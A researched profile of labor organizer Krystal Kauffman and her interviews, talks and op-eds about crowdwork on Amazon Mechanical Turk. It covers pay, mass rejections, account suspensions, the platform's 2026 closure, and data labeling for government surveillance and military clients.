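# Krystal Kauffman on crowdwork: interviews, talks, op-eds and media coverage

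## Who is Krystal Kauffman, and where has she spoken about crowdwork?

Krystal Kauffman is a US-based labor organizer and researcher who speaks and writes about crowdwork, which is paid work that companies split into small tasks and offer online to a large, dispersed pool of people. She did this work herself for years on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace that Amazon opened in late 2005. In August 2026, Amazon said it would close MTurk on 30 September. Kauffman became an organizer in 2020 with Turkopticon, an advocacy group run by MTurk workers, and later joined the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a research body independent of the technology industry. She talks mostly about data work, which involves labeling, sorting, transcribing, checking and moderating data, often to train or test AI systems.

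### How a task moved through Mechanical Turk

Companies, academics and anyone else with small jobs to hand out could post them on MTurk as requesters. Workers, who call themselves Turkers, did the jobs from home for a fee per task. Amazon called each task a "Human Intelligence Task", or HIT. It recommended the service to businesses for jobs that people still did better than computers, such as moderating content or removing duplicate records, and listed lower labor costs among the benefits. Kauffman writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that more than 500,000 workers had at one time signed up. This figure counts registrations, not how many people were working at any given moment.

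The requester wrote the instructions for a HIT, set its price and decided which workers could take it. Requesters screened workers partly by their qualifications. Workers answered long questionnaires about themselves, including which devices they owned and where they shopped, and their answers helped determine which tasks they could take. For certain tasks, they also had to study training material and pass a test. Requesters also screened workers by approval rating, the share of a worker's reviewed tasks that requesters had accepted. Kauffman and Adrienne Williams, a labor organizer and former Amazon delivery driver, wrote in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* (2023) that most requesters turned away anyone below 99%. To meet that threshold, a worker with 1,000 reviewed tasks could have no more than ten rejections.

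A worker who met the conditions accepted the HIT, completed it and submitted the result for the requester to review. The worker received the fee only if the requester accepted the result. If the requester rejected it, the requester still kept the work, and the worker's approval rating fell. The worker could write to ask for a reason and sometimes revise and resubmit, according to *AI Isn't Artificial or Intelligent*, a December 2022 Vice feature by Chloe Xiang.

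In *Done Data Work?* (2026), Kauffman describes her work for GeoHIVE, a requester that joined the platform in 2015 and posted satellite and aerial photographs for workers to mark up. She qualified for its tasks in late 2016, and then looked for nesting cranes, whales and, in the Galápagos Islands, tortoises. A task typically had 10 to 15 photographs and paid between 25 and 65 cents for the set.

Kauffman told Vice that she had to supply her social security number, driver's license and bank details to register as a worker, while requesters could enter invented names and email addresses. She made the same point at a public event in July 2024, which became the podcast episode *Data Workers, In Their Own Voices* (Rand and Hendrix, 2024). She said there that Google was fairly open about putting its name on its tasks, but that she also knew of 26 accounts that all shared one name.

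### From campaign organizing to research

Before joining MTurk, Kauffman spent a decade organizing political and issue campaigns and four years studying geology, according to her speaker biography for *The Color of Surveillance* (2024), a conference of Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology. She studied at Lake Superior State University in Michigan, according to her biography for MozFest's *Uniting the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers Behind AI* (2023). In 2015 she fell ill and needed to work from home, but no company in her small community offered that. She signed up to MTurk to help pay her bills and also took tasks on Prolific, a similar platform. She says she worked from the moment she woke until she was too exhausted to continue.

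Kauffman often mentions her illness because it bears on an argument about MTurk. According to Kauffman, Amazon and its supporters have long held that MTurk was never meant to provide a full-time job, and others have said that workers chose to accept low pay. She answers that she relied on it as a full-time job and had "no meaningful choice", and that single parents, caregivers and people with disabilities were in the same position. Her case shows that some people depended on MTurk for a living, but not how many.

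Kauffman joined Turkopticon at the beginning of 2020, when it was already more than a decade old. It grew out of two tasks that Lilly Irani, a researcher in California, posted to MTurk in 2008. In one, Irani asked workers for short poems, and in the other she asked what they would put in a "Bill of Rights". Many replied that employers should not be able to refuse payment without explanation, as one of Turkopticon's founders recalled in an interview published online by the German trade union IG Metall. The founders responded by building a website where workers could review requesters to warn other workers before they accepted a task. In their paper *Turkopticon*, Irani and Silberman called it an "activist system" and presented it as a response to what they saw as the invisibility of workers on the platform.

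The review site later became an organizing group, and Irani's history of the project from 2009 to 2024 covers that change. With no shared workplace, its organizers built contacts through social media and worker forums, and held meetings that people in different time zones could drop into when they had time. Kauffman says the organizers also met with Amazon's MTurk teams to pass on complaints and propose fixes.

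By February 2024 she was also a research fellow at DAIR, which was founded and is directed by Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team. Kauffman's main work there has been on the Data Workers' Inquiry, which DAIR runs with the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin. The project is modeled on a 100-question survey that Karl Marx drew up for workers in 1880, but here the workers choose the questions themselves, investigate their own workplaces with their colleagues, and publish the results as reports, films, comics, zines or podcasts. By its own count, the project has 19 of these researchers, in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany.

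Kauffman is one of the project's convenors. In an essay for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, she describes helping the worker-researchers choose a method, an audience and a form, then proofreading their work. With Miceli, Dinika and four others, she also co-wrote *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, which sets out the method for other scholars.

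Her most recent title is Public Voices Fellow on Technology in the Public Interest with the OpEd Project, a US organization that trains people from under-represented groups to write opinion articles. She was a fellow by February 2026.

It is less clear which of her older titles still apply. She was co-chair of Turkopticon in 2023 and its lead organizer in November 2024. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Krystal Kauffman*, a notice of her research stay there in January and February 2025, still lists her as lead organizer, but DAIR's *Krystal Kauffman*, an undated staff profile, calls her the "former lead organizer". Turkopticon's review of 2025 credits that year's interviews and talks to two other organizers, so she may have stepped back during the year. The note under her February 2026 article lists her as a current DAIR fellow. The note under her September article calls her a "former" MTurk worker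 and then lists Turkopticon and DAIR, so it is unclear whether "former" applies to those roles too.

One of those two other organizers is Krista Pawloski, and readers can easily mistake her for Kauffman. Both women did MTurk tasks and organized with Turkopticon, and they have shared at least two panels. The Georgetown program lists them a few lines apart and misspells Pawloski's surname. But Pawloski spent most of her adult life in the printing industry and turned to MTurk because her child needed her at home. She spoke to the *Guardian*, *Business Insider* and the podcast *Digital Dominoes* in 2025, and the quotations from "Krista" there are hers, not Kauffman's.

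### Interviews, events and articles, 2022 to 2026

Most of Kauffman's speaking events were in 2024, when the Data Workers' Inquiry went public. Its *Events* page lists her as a speaker on the launch panel on 8 July, with the Kenyan organizers Mophat Okinyi and Richard Mathenge, and as moderator of another panel two weeks later. In October she was on the panel for INDL's *The Data Workers' Inquiry* (2024), a keynote session at a digital-labor conference in Chile, and in November she spoke at Georgetown. The Weizenbaum Institute also mentions a talk at the European Parliament but gives no date. TechCrunch's *The women in AI making a difference* (2024) lists her among the people profiled in its series.

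Some of these appearances have a public description but no transcript. The descriptions show the topics but are poor evidence of what she said about them. Two are podcast interviews: Ally and Peter's *Krystal Kauffman* (an episode of *The World We Are Building*) and The People's AI's *The Invisible (and Underpaid) Data Workers Behind the "Magic" of AI*. Another is a video panel in the Sundance Institute's *Tackling the Ethics of AI*, where she, Okinyi, Mathenge and the sociologist Milagros Miceli discussed their part in Valerie Veatch's documentary *Ghost in the Machine*, which premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026. The Capacitor Collective's book *Notes Toward a Digital Workers' Inquiry* also includes an interview with "Krystal K and Phil, Turkopticon", and Krystal K is almost certainly Kauffman.

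| Date | Outlet or event | Format | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Vice | Feature article that quotes her | Human labor behind AI; rejected work |
| 2023 | MozFest | Panel, with Krista Pawloski | Organizing MTurk workers across countries |
| 2023 | Stanford Social Innovation Review | Article, with Adrienne Williams | What AI does to the workers who build it |
| 22 February 2024 | TechCrunch | Entry in a profile series | Women working in AI |
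| 2024 | *The World We Are Building* (Ally and Peter) | Podcast interview (description only) | Gig workers' role in data labeling |
| 8 July 2024 | Data Workers' Inquiry | Online launch panel, as speaker | How data workers organize |
| 22 July 2024 | Data Workers' Inquiry | Online panel, as moderator | Insecure conditions in data work |
| 28 July 2024 | Tech Policy Press (Rand and Hendrix) | Podcast made from the launch event (transcript) | Trauma, unknown clients, unrecognized skill |
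| 28–30 October 2024 | INDL, Santiago | Conference keynote panel | Workers as researchers |
| 18 November 2024 | Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology | Conference panel, with Pawloski and others | Data workers' part in surveillance |
| Undated, about 2024–25 | European Parliament (Weizenbaum Institute) | Talk at an event | Organizing in digital labor |
| Undated, 2024 or later | Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung blog (Kauffman) | Essay | Being both data worker and researcher |
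| December 2025 | The People's AI | Podcast interview (description and timestamps only) | Data labeling, low pay, organizing |
| About early 2026 | Sundance Institute | Video panel (description only) | *Ghost in the Machine* and international labor |
| 26 February 2026 | Tech Policy Press (Kauffman) | Op-ed | Data work for the US military |
| 1 September 2026 | Tech Policy Press (Kauffman) | Op-ed | The closure of MTurk |
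| Undated | Capacitor Collective | Book interview | Turkopticon |

Over these four years Kauffman went from being quoted by reporters as a worker to writing under her own name. Vice introduced her in the first sentence of its article as someone who had been a Turker for seven years, and mentioned only much further down that she helped lead Turkopticon. It also quoted several academics, who supplied most of the analysis. A year later she co-wrote an article with Williams, in which one passage begins "One of us has been a 'Turker'" and then switches to an "I" that can only be Kauffman. She wrote the two 2026 Tech Policy Press op-eds alone, and ended each with a demand. In February she asked platforms to let workers opt out of weapons and surveillance projects, and in September she urged readers to press their representatives in Congress over the hidden labor behind AI.

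The change was gradual, and she kept giving interviews throughout. It shows in how she used the story of a task that asked her to mark border crossings on aerial photographs. In 2023, the joint article gave it a few sentences. She told it at the launch event in July 2024, as something she had "spoken about a lot", and in February 2026 she built a whole op-ed around it.

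## What does she say about pay, rejected work and management by software?

### Pay and unpaid time

Kauffman often explains pay through particular tasks. In Turkopticon's *We are the foundation of AI models!*, she describes a kind of task she often saw on MTurk, where workers name the emotion in a sentence. In her example, Mark drops his ice cream cone and begins to cry. The worker chooses from eight answers, and sadness, anger, regret and frustration could all be right. She took a minute or two over the question. She earned $3 for a hundred tasks in nearly two hours, or a little over $1.50 an hour.

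The notes for her December 2025 interview on The People's AI mention a "10 cents a minute" rule without explaining it. This was probably the lowest rate at which workers thought a task worth taking, and it comes to $6 an hour. The federal minimum wage was $7.25 at the time, but Turkers had no right to it because Amazon classed them as independent contractors. US law gives contractors no minimum wage, as Irani points out.

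In the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2023), Kauffman and Williams write that US data workers typically make "little above minimum wage". This refers to data work in general, while her $1.50 figure comes from one set of tasks, so they can both be true. Neither is an average of her own earnings. Kauffman and Williams add that workers in poorer countries may take home less than $1.50 an hour, and that Amazon paid some workers abroad in gift cards. Turkopticon's *Managed by code* (2023) describes one of them, who had more than 210,000 accepted tasks but could spend the earnings only on Amazon's site, and bought things there for friends and relatives in exchange for cash.

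Hourly rates like these also leave out the time workers spent looking for tasks. The Atlantic (2018) described a worker called Erica, who had a high rating and had completed more than 6,000 surveys but still had to watch the site constantly, without pay, because other workers quickly took the best tasks. Turkopticon's organizers made the same complaint three years later in *Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers Launch Effort To Push Back Against Exploitative Labor Practices* (2021), a press release for their fundraising campaign.

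For a more recent study, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a branch of the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median paid week was 29 hours, which comes to $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours would earn $435 for 37 hours, or about $11.76 an hour.

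This supports what Kauffman says about unpaid time, but it doesn't measure pay on MTurk. The study covers people who work for big technology companies' contractors, who may earn more than people who pick up single tasks on an open marketplace. It is also a small survey by organizations that campaign on the issue.

Kauffman disputes the idea that repetitiveness and low pay make this work unskilled. She told Vice that preparing for the qualification tests gave workers knowledge they hadn't had before. "There is a constant learning there," she said. In the union survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. This gives her some support, because it suggests that the work requires preparation.

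### The AI Insights rejections

Kauffman has told the story of one requester, AI Insights, in at least four places. The fullest version is her April 2023 Turkopticon post, *On the AI insights Issue, We’re not Able to Make any Retroactive Changes*. AI Insights first ran a single batch of tasks in the summer of 2022 and accepted the results, which gave it a 99% approval rating as a requester. On 19 August it posted two more batches, totaling more than 70,000 tasks. Each task took a click or two and paid one cent. Summer was a slow season, so workers started right away, and some did hundreds.

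According to Turkopticon's *Open Letter to Amazon Mturk*, AI Insights rejected every task shortly after the worker submitted it, over 75,000 in all, and kept the results without paying. The letter also reports that AI Insights' approval rating fell to 5% the next day.

The 70,000 tasks were worth only $700 at a cent each, so the damage to workers' ratings was the bigger loss. One worker told Turkopticon that AI Insights could keep the $1.31 it owed if the rejections were removed from the record. Another worker had joined MTurk that same day.

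Workers wrote to AI Insights and got no answer. Some who wrote to Amazon heard nothing either, and others learned that it didn't get involved in disputes between workers and requesters. This matched its terms of use, in which Amazon said it was "not a party to the transactions" and so not responsible for resolving disputes. But in guidance on fair rejection that Turkopticon quoted in its open letter, Amazon advised requesters to reject work when workers were clearly making no effort, and called it inappropriate to penalize them for mistakes caused by unclear instructions.

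Requesters had 30 days to reverse a rejection, but more than 40 days after the rejections, a few workers found that theirs had disappeared. Turkopticon asked those affected to fill in a form and reported the results in *Amazon, we need some answers*. The 35 people who replied had submitted 3,639 tasks. Four of them had seen reversals, covering 121 tasks. The organizers could not find out whether Amazon or the requester had made the reversals, or why they stopped the same day. Kauffman took this as proof that rejections could be reversed after the deadline, though Amazon kept telling her they could not.

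She also writes that several Amazon representatives admitted the rejections were unfair and said AI Insights had rejected the work because of a coding error it made in its own task. At a meeting in March 2023, an Amazon engineer promised to look into a possible solution. A few weeks later, Amazon sent the one-sentence refusal that she used as her title. Irani records that Pawloski described the same admission on a Mozilla podcast, but Pawloski and Kauffman were both organizers in the dispute.

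Accounts differ on what AI Insights did next. Kauffman told Vice in December 2022 that it had promptly left the platform but still had an account it could reactivate. In 2023, she and Williams wrote in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it had come back under a new name. The evidence for this seems to be in her April post, where she says an Amazon representative asked if the organizers knew the new name. Amazon's staff apparently believed that AI Insights had returned, but none of these sources identifies the new account. AI Insights may also have left less promptly than Kauffman told Vice, since Turkopticon reported on its blog soon after the 30-day deadline that workers had recently picked up other tasks from it. These reports are consistent if AI Insights stayed for some weeks, left, and later returned.

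Kauffman and Williams call the case "wage theft". In her own post, Kauffman says AI Insights broke MTurk's terms of service, but she concedes that Amazon's business practices "may be technically legal".

### How one batch lowers a rating

Suppose a worker has 5,000 accepted tasks and no rejections, and then a requester rejects 100. The worker's approval rating becomes 5,000 ÷ 5,100, or 98.04%, which is below the usual 99% threshold. To return to 99%, the worker needs *x* further acceptances, with no new rejections, such that:

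(5,000 + *x*) ÷ (5,100 + *x*) = 0.99

This gives *x* = 4,900, so the worker has to do almost as many tasks again as they have already done on the platform. In general, it takes 99 accepted tasks to offset each rejection.

The real figure may have been lower. According to Amazon's *QualificationRequirement*, a technical page for requesters, the company stored the rating as a whole number, but the page doesn't include the rounding method. If Amazon rounded to the nearest whole number, 98.5% would have counted as 99%, and 1,567 acceptances would have been enough. Amazon also gave anyone with fewer than 100 submitted tasks a 100% rating, so that one early rejection would not ruin a newcomer's rating. But early rejections would count once the worker reached 100 tasks, because the rating covered every submitted task.

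A bad batch of rejections could hurt a newer worker's rating far more than that of a worker with a long record. Turkopticon's main proposal was meant to address this. In its petition, *End the Harm of Mass Rejections*, it asked Amazon to count only the first ten rejections a day toward a worker's rating when a requester rejected all work. Workers would still not be paid for the other rejected tasks. The table shows how 100 rejections in one day would affect the ratings of workers with no earlier rejections, before rounding.

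| Accepted tasks before the batch | Rating after 100 rejections | Further acceptances needed to reach 99% | Rating if only ten rejections counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 83.33% | 9,400 | 98.04% |
| 1,000 | 90.91% | 8,900 | 99.01% |
| 5,000 | 98.04% | 4,900 | 99.80% |
| 100,000 | 99.90% | None | 99.99% |

The limit would have protected most workers with at least 1,000 accepted tasks, but not the newest workers. It also had a gap, because a requester who accepted a few tasks and rejected the rest would not, strictly, have rejected all work. The petition did not ask Amazon to abolish rejections, and it acknowledged that some workers did bad work.

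Workers also had trouble finding tasks to rebuild their ratings. According to Turkopticon, they often had to take the worst-paid tasks until their ratings improved. One worker in its report had gone six months without a new rejection and completed thousands of tasks, but still had not returned to a 99% rating.

Amazon told Vice that requesters rejected less than 1% of tasks overall and that workers could check a requester's record before accepting a task. It also said it monitored mass rejections and had improved its process since the AI Insights case.

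A low overall rejection rate doesn't show that mass rejections were harmless. If requesters reviewed 7 million tasks and rejected only the 70,000 from AI Insights, the rate would be 1%, but the people who worked on that batch would have had almost all their work on it rejected. If the average rate was just under 1%, a worker with an average record would only just meet a 99% approval threshold.

Checking the requester's record would not have helped in this case, because AI Insights had a 99% rating when workers took its tasks. Amazon said in *Important updates on MTurk marketplace integrity, Worker identity and Requester tools* that it investigated when rejections "appear unusually high", to make sure requesters weren't penalizing workers unfairly. But the organizers' account suggests that most of the rejections Amazon's staff agreed were unfair still stayed on workers' records. In a later,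 undated post, *Mass rejections are still very real*, Turkopticon described another mass rejection, after which some workers got reversals and others saw no change.

Amazon might reasonably have thought it too expensive to investigate disputes over a few cents, which would be a reason to limit the effect of rejections automatically, as the petition proposed. Turkopticon noted that workers on another crowdwork platform could appeal to that company if a requester ignored them for a week.

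### Identity checks and suspended accounts

Kauffman objects that MTurk checked the identity of workers but not of requesters. She and Williams argue that this let a requester with a bad reputation start again under another name. Workers could not do this because a second account broke Amazon's terms.

Her other main complaint is that software locked people out of their accounts by mistake. In her 2026 op-ed on the closure, Kauffman says "archaic security mechanisms" could ban workers who shared an internet address, even if they were relatives in the same home. Turkopticon gives an example in *Managed by code*, for which Kauffman was the contact. The system flagged a woman's account after it detected her and her son working over the same wifi. She lost access to the account and its earnings for two weeks. Amazon ignored her appeal until Turkopticon took up her case, then investigated and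 admitted a mistake.

Larger lockouts followed in 2024. Kauffman told Computer Weekly (*Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation*) that after one began in January, the organizers spent two weeks going back and forth with Amazon about the cause. When the suspended workers met to compare notes, they traced it to a particular task within half an hour. In 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They’re Locked Out of Their Work and Money*, which probably concerns the same incident, Kauffman said Turkopticon had heard from about 30 workers, some of whom could not withdraw money they had earned.

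The next round of suspensions began in May and grew sharply in late August. It affected US workers whose Amazon Payments accounts, which they were paid through, had stopped working for MTurk but still worked for shopping on Amazon. By the end of the first week of September, 305 workers had reported suspensions to Turkopticon, and the group had confirmed 146 reinstatements when Computer Weekly published its article. Kauffman described a 68-year-old man who could not buy food or pay rent. She said even a short suspension put people behind, because "you've still missed two weeks of pay". Amazon advised some workers to open new accounts, which meant losing all the qualifications they had earned. Pawloski said Amazon then banned two workers who did so.

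Amazon replied that the problem had affected "a relatively small subset" of workers and that it had fixed every account. It disputed Turkopticon's reinstatement figures and timeline but declined to clarify the dates. Turkopticon counted only people who found its form, so we can't tell from its count how many workers Amazon suspended. The cause is also uncertain. Kauffman blames "faulty algorithms" for suspensions in general, but here the workers suspected a payments glitch, and Amazon did not explain what had gone wrong.

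### The closure

CNBC reported on 25 August 2026 that Amazon would close MTurk on 30 September. Kauffman published her op-ed a week later. She writes that only a fraction of workers and requesters saw the yellow banner announcing the closure on the site, and that most of the workers she came across heard the news from each other. On 27 August, just under five weeks before the closure, Amazon sent a bulk email thanking workers and asking them to update their payment details.

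In the banner, Amazon said only that it had decided to close the service "following an assessment". The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) found no further explanation. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) also reported the closure that week. Pawloski told CNBC that MTurk had been declining for years, as Amazon invested less in it and workers moved to competing platforms.

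MTurk closed on schedule, and in *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), Amazon promised to pay for all approved work. Requesters could still reject finished tasks until 30 October, and anything they had not reviewed by then would be approved automatically. Workers had until the same date to confirm their payment details, but on 12 November Amazon extended this deadline to the end of the month. It did not mention compensation for lost future income.

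Kauffman mainly blames the technology companies, which she argues built businesses on exploited labor and can "just walk away" when those businesses no longer suit them. She also blames the US government for leaving data workers with few protections. Her claim that the closure will affect hundreds of thousands of workers is harder to support, because Amazon has not said how many were still active.

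### Did workers choose this?

Some workers did use MTurk as the optional side work its defenders describe. One respondent in Gizmodo's older article *Horror Stories From Inside Amazon's Mechanical Turk* was a full-time teacher who did surveys for extra money and avoided "batch work for pennies". In one survey that Gizmodo cited, 38% of respondents felt extremely positive about the platform. Pawloski also described it to CNBC as meaningful income with flexible hours.

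Kauffman agrees that MTurk was flexible, but she had depended on it for a living and felt she had no choice. Sherry Stanley, who led Turkopticon before her, felt the same way. She lived in rural West Virginia without transport as the coal mines closed. "You may think everyone has a choice; I didn't," Stanley wrote, in a passage that Irani reproduces. According to Turkopticon, the International Labour Organization found in 2016 that MTurk was the primary income of 37% of its workers. That figure is a decade old, but it suggests that a large minority of workers depended on MTurk as Kauffman did.

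The teacher had a salary and could turn down badly paid tasks, while someone with no other income could not. Kauffman can consistently criticize both the platform and its closure, because people with few alternatives may accept bad terms and still be worse off when the work disappears. Even a worker who freely accepted the pay did not choose to have good work rejected or an account suspended by mistake.

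### Changes to the law

Turkopticon used petitions and meetings for years to push for its proposed limit on rejections, but Amazon never adopted it. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Kauffman and Williams therefore look for solutions outside the platform. They think it is not yet feasible to unionize hundreds of thousands of people across some 200 countries. Instead, they call for sectoral bargaining in countries that allow it, so that workers can negotiate terms for a whole industry rather than with one employer. They also want labor organizations to be willing to sanction companies when workers file complaints of unfair labor practices.

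They point to Appen, another data company, as evidence that organizing can work. In 2023, the company dismissed six workers, apparently in retaliation for organizing. A few weeks later, the Alphabet Workers Union announced that the workers had got their jobs back, with back pay.

US antitrust law was also an obstacle for Turkers. Irani explains that it treats independent contractors as separate businesses, so they risk being accused of price fixing if they agree on rates. To win a minimum wage, Turkers would have to change the law or show that they were really employees. She thinks showing this would be harder for them than for Uber drivers, because each Turker worked for many requesters.

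In her 2026 op-ed, Kauffman criticizes the lack of a "comprehensive federal framework" for data workers but doesn't say what it should contain. A minimum wage could have secured pay for the AI Insights workers, but it would not have repaired their ratings. To do that, the law would also have to cover how platforms score and exclude people. The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers both employment status and algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, judge or exclude workers. The Next Web reports that it applies to platforms for small tasks, and that member states had until December 2026 to bring in national rules, three months after MTurk closed.

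## What does she say about surveillance, hidden purposes and mental strain?

Kauffman talks both about companies watching data workers and about data workers labeling pictures or recordings that someone may later use to watch other people. She has said much more about the labeling, mainly through the story of a task in which she was asked to mark border crossings.

### Watching the workers

In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Kauffman and Williams write that many workers are under "constant surveillance", which invades their privacy and holds them to quotas that endanger their health. The passage is about workers in general and gives no example from MTurk. It may draw more on Williams's time as an Amazon driver than on Kauffman's own work.

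Some data companies monitor people closely. On Rand and Hendrix's podcast, Rand summarized Miceli as saying that data workers can lose their jobs for looking away from the screen too long. Appen stopped using screen-monitoring software after working with Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that assesses working conditions on digital platforms. Kauffman and Williams do not say that Amazon watched Turkers' screens.

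Turkopticon's organizers say Amazon officials tried to "infiltrate" almost all of the group's worker forums. The charge is serious, but the article gives no names or dates, doesn't explain how the organizers recognized the officials, and includes no reply from Amazon. The organizers also met openly with Amazon's MTurk teams, so an employee might have joined a forum just to read complaints. Kauffman doesn't repeat the charge in her op-ed on the closure.

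### The border-crossing task

Kauffman liked GeoHIVE's tasks because they reminded her of geology, which she had had to give up. In her February 2026 op-ed, she says she looked forward to them and felt she was doing something good. She marked wildlife, and she also marked solar panels in neighborhoods that were plainly American.

Several years after GeoHIVE first appeared on MTurk, she opened a task that involved marking border crossings. The examples showed footpaths and lone tire tracks in a sandy area with low, sparse shrubs. The instructions didn't include the location or the purpose of the work. She tried to tell herself that the people there needed food or water, or that someone was planning roads. But she kept feeling that the data would help catch them, and she stopped after a few sets. The work paid 25 to 65 cents for 10 to 15 photographs.

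She stopped doing GeoHIVE's tasks, and she and other workers looked into the company. They found that it belonged to Maxar, a satellite-imagery business with US government contracts.

Her earlier accounts were less detailed. In 2023, she and Williams asked whether her labels had trained AI to find refugees, and whether the aim was to help or detain them. They didn't name the requester or mention that she had stopped. In July 2024, she said she stopped because she "didn't want to be responsible for anything bad coming to anybody", but she still left open what the images were for. The notes for her December 2025 interview on The People's AI list a segment on border crossings and "unknowable end uses".

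The 2026 op-ed is the first of the three accounts to name GeoHIVE and Maxar. Kauffman is also more certain in it about the project's purpose. After listing the innocent explanations she had considered, she writes "but I knew better", although she later allows that the project may have been a good one. The three accounts don't contradict each other. Her greater certainty seems to come from what she learned about GeoHIVE's owner, since she reports nothing new about the task itself.

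### What the company said about GeoHIVE

DigitalGlobe, the satellite company that created GeoHIVE, publicly announced it in October 2015 as a service for federal clients, according to GovConWire's *Tony Frazier DigitalGlobe Taps Into Crowdsourced GEOINT With GeoHIVE Community* (2015). In *Curious About the Buzz Over Crowdsourcing*, the company invited US citizens to join paid campaigns and said it wanted to help the US government and its allies "protect our national security interests". It called the scheme "Uber for imagery analysis" and promised members T-shirts and mugs.

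DigitalGlobe became part of Maxar in 2017. In 2025, Maxar split into Vantor, which kept the satellite imagery, and Lanteris, which makes spacecraft. The Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation* gives the same ownership history.

GeoHIVE was more open than many requesters on MTurk, where companies could use invented names. Anyone who looked it up could have learned that it worked for the government, but Kauffman says she saw no reason to look until the border task. Even a worker who did look could not find out who had ordered a particular task or why.

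Her wildlife tasks may have had no hidden purpose. Maxar's *The Rise of the HIVE*, a 2019 company post, lists the Canadian Wildlife Service and Parks Canada as customers. It also lists the US Department of Defense and IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies. By then, more than 3,000 people had worked on over 700 campaigns.

An earlier post, Maxar's *The Power of a Human Network* (2018), describes a campaign much like the task Kauffman remembers. A customer wanted to find smuggling and human trafficking across Algeria's borders, so GeoHIVE asked its crowd to tag every road and tire track that crossed into Tunisia, Libya or Mali. In less than three hours, the crowd found 2,315 tire tracks and five paved roads in an area of 2,236 square kilometers.

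The desert, the tire tracks and the rough date match Kauffman's account, but this may not have been her task. She also remembers footpaths, which the post doesn't mention, and she doesn't give the year. The company presented tagging tire tracks at borders as a new service, so it may have run similar campaigns elsewhere.

If it was the Algerian campaign, she had reason to worry. A search for smugglers could lead to the arrest of the migrants traveling with them, though it could also help trafficking victims. The post doesn't name the customer or report what happened next. It describes training data for AI as a separate kind of campaign. The Algerian tags seem to have been the finished product, so her labels may not have trained AI.

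### Maxar's government contracts

Kauffman cites Maxar contracts from 2019, 2020 and 2022, and the company's announcements confirm most of what she says about them. Maxar announced several defense and intelligence contracts (Maxar, 2019), a contract with the Department of Homeland Security (Maxar, 2020) and a larger group of government awards (Maxar, 2022).

| Announced | Value | Customers | Work |
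|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | More than $95 million | Air Force, Special Operations Command, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, classified customers | Machine learning and analysis of satellite imagery; more than $12 million of it classified |
| June 2020 | $23 million over five years | Department of Homeland Security | A system to track the behavior of vehicles in near-real time |
| April 2022 | Up to $202 million over six years | Nine government customers, eight of them in defense or intelligence | AI, data analysis, mapping, software and training |

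She describes the $202 million as a single contract, but it was the maximum value of 27 separate awards.

None of the announcements mentions GeoHIVE. The 2019 one mentions crowdsourcing for Special Operations Command and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but it doesn't say who made up the crowd. The Homeland Security contract seems closest to a border task, but it was for tracking vehicles, and Maxar may have won it after Kauffman stopped. The records show who owned GeoHIVE and that the military was a customer, but her belief that someone may have used her labels to catch people is an inference.

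Her op-ed includes no comment from Vantor, and the company does not appear to have answered her publicly. But it is open about its customers. On its website, Vantor claims to power 90% of the US government's "foundational geospatial intelligence". In an August announcement, Vantor (2026) said its new head of US government business would focus on getting new capabilities to "warfighters".

### Appen and the US military

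Kauffman published her February op-ed three days after the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom, reported that Appen had worked for the US military. The full report appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026). The reporters saw $17 million in contracts for language projects between 2005 and 2020. About $145,000 of that, less than 1%, was for work connected with the Rivet Joint, a spy plane that intercepts communications.

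Two other contracts mentioned Somali, one for a database of telephone conversations and transcripts used to build speech recognition, and the other for Air Force research on speech and audio technology. Sanctions made it hard for Appen to pay people in Somalia, so it looked for Somali speakers in Kenya.

One of them, whom the reporters call Ismail, left Somalia as a child and worked for Appen from a Kenyan refugee camp on and off between 2015 and 2018. He transcribed short recordings of news reports, public meetings and people talking in markets. He thought the pay was good, but he and his friends used to ask each other what the work was for. Appen's platform hid even the project manager's name.

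The reporters could not establish whether Ismail's tasks were for a military contract, or whether anyone used Appen's data to process what the planes intercepted. They asked several US military units for records, and one sent 720 fully redacted pages. Appen did not respond to their requests for comment. But on a 2022 event page, it had promoted a unit called Figure Eight Federal that supplied the US government with data labeled by people.

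Kauffman's summary goes further than the investigation. She writes that the workers had unknowingly worked for the US military and contributed to systems used to surveil countries, most recently Palestine and Venezuela. The reporters wrote only that workers may have done so. They reported that Rivet Joint planes had flown near Venezuela and, after Hamas's attack on Israel, in the eastern Mediterranean, but they did not connect Appen's data to those flights.

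One of the reporters, Niamh McIntyre, was less cautious a month later in *Uber for Military Surveillance* (2026), an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. She said that in some cases Somali refugees in Kenya were "ultimately working for a military" involved in conflict in their home country. This is probably true of some of them, because Appen recruited Somali speakers there and sold Somali data to military units. But the investigation doesn't identify which workers or tasks were involved.

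### Would an opt-out work?

Kauffman proposes that platforms let workers opt out of projects that build or maintain weapons or surveillance systems. If she can miss out on a task because she ticked a box saying she doesn't own an iPhone, she asks, why can't she tick one to avoid work she objects to?

The box would be easy to add, but someone would have to tell the platform which tasks it covered, and often only the requester or its customer would know. Kauffman accepts that some work is classified. A requester could mark a task as surveillance without naming the customer, but for some projects even that might reveal too much.

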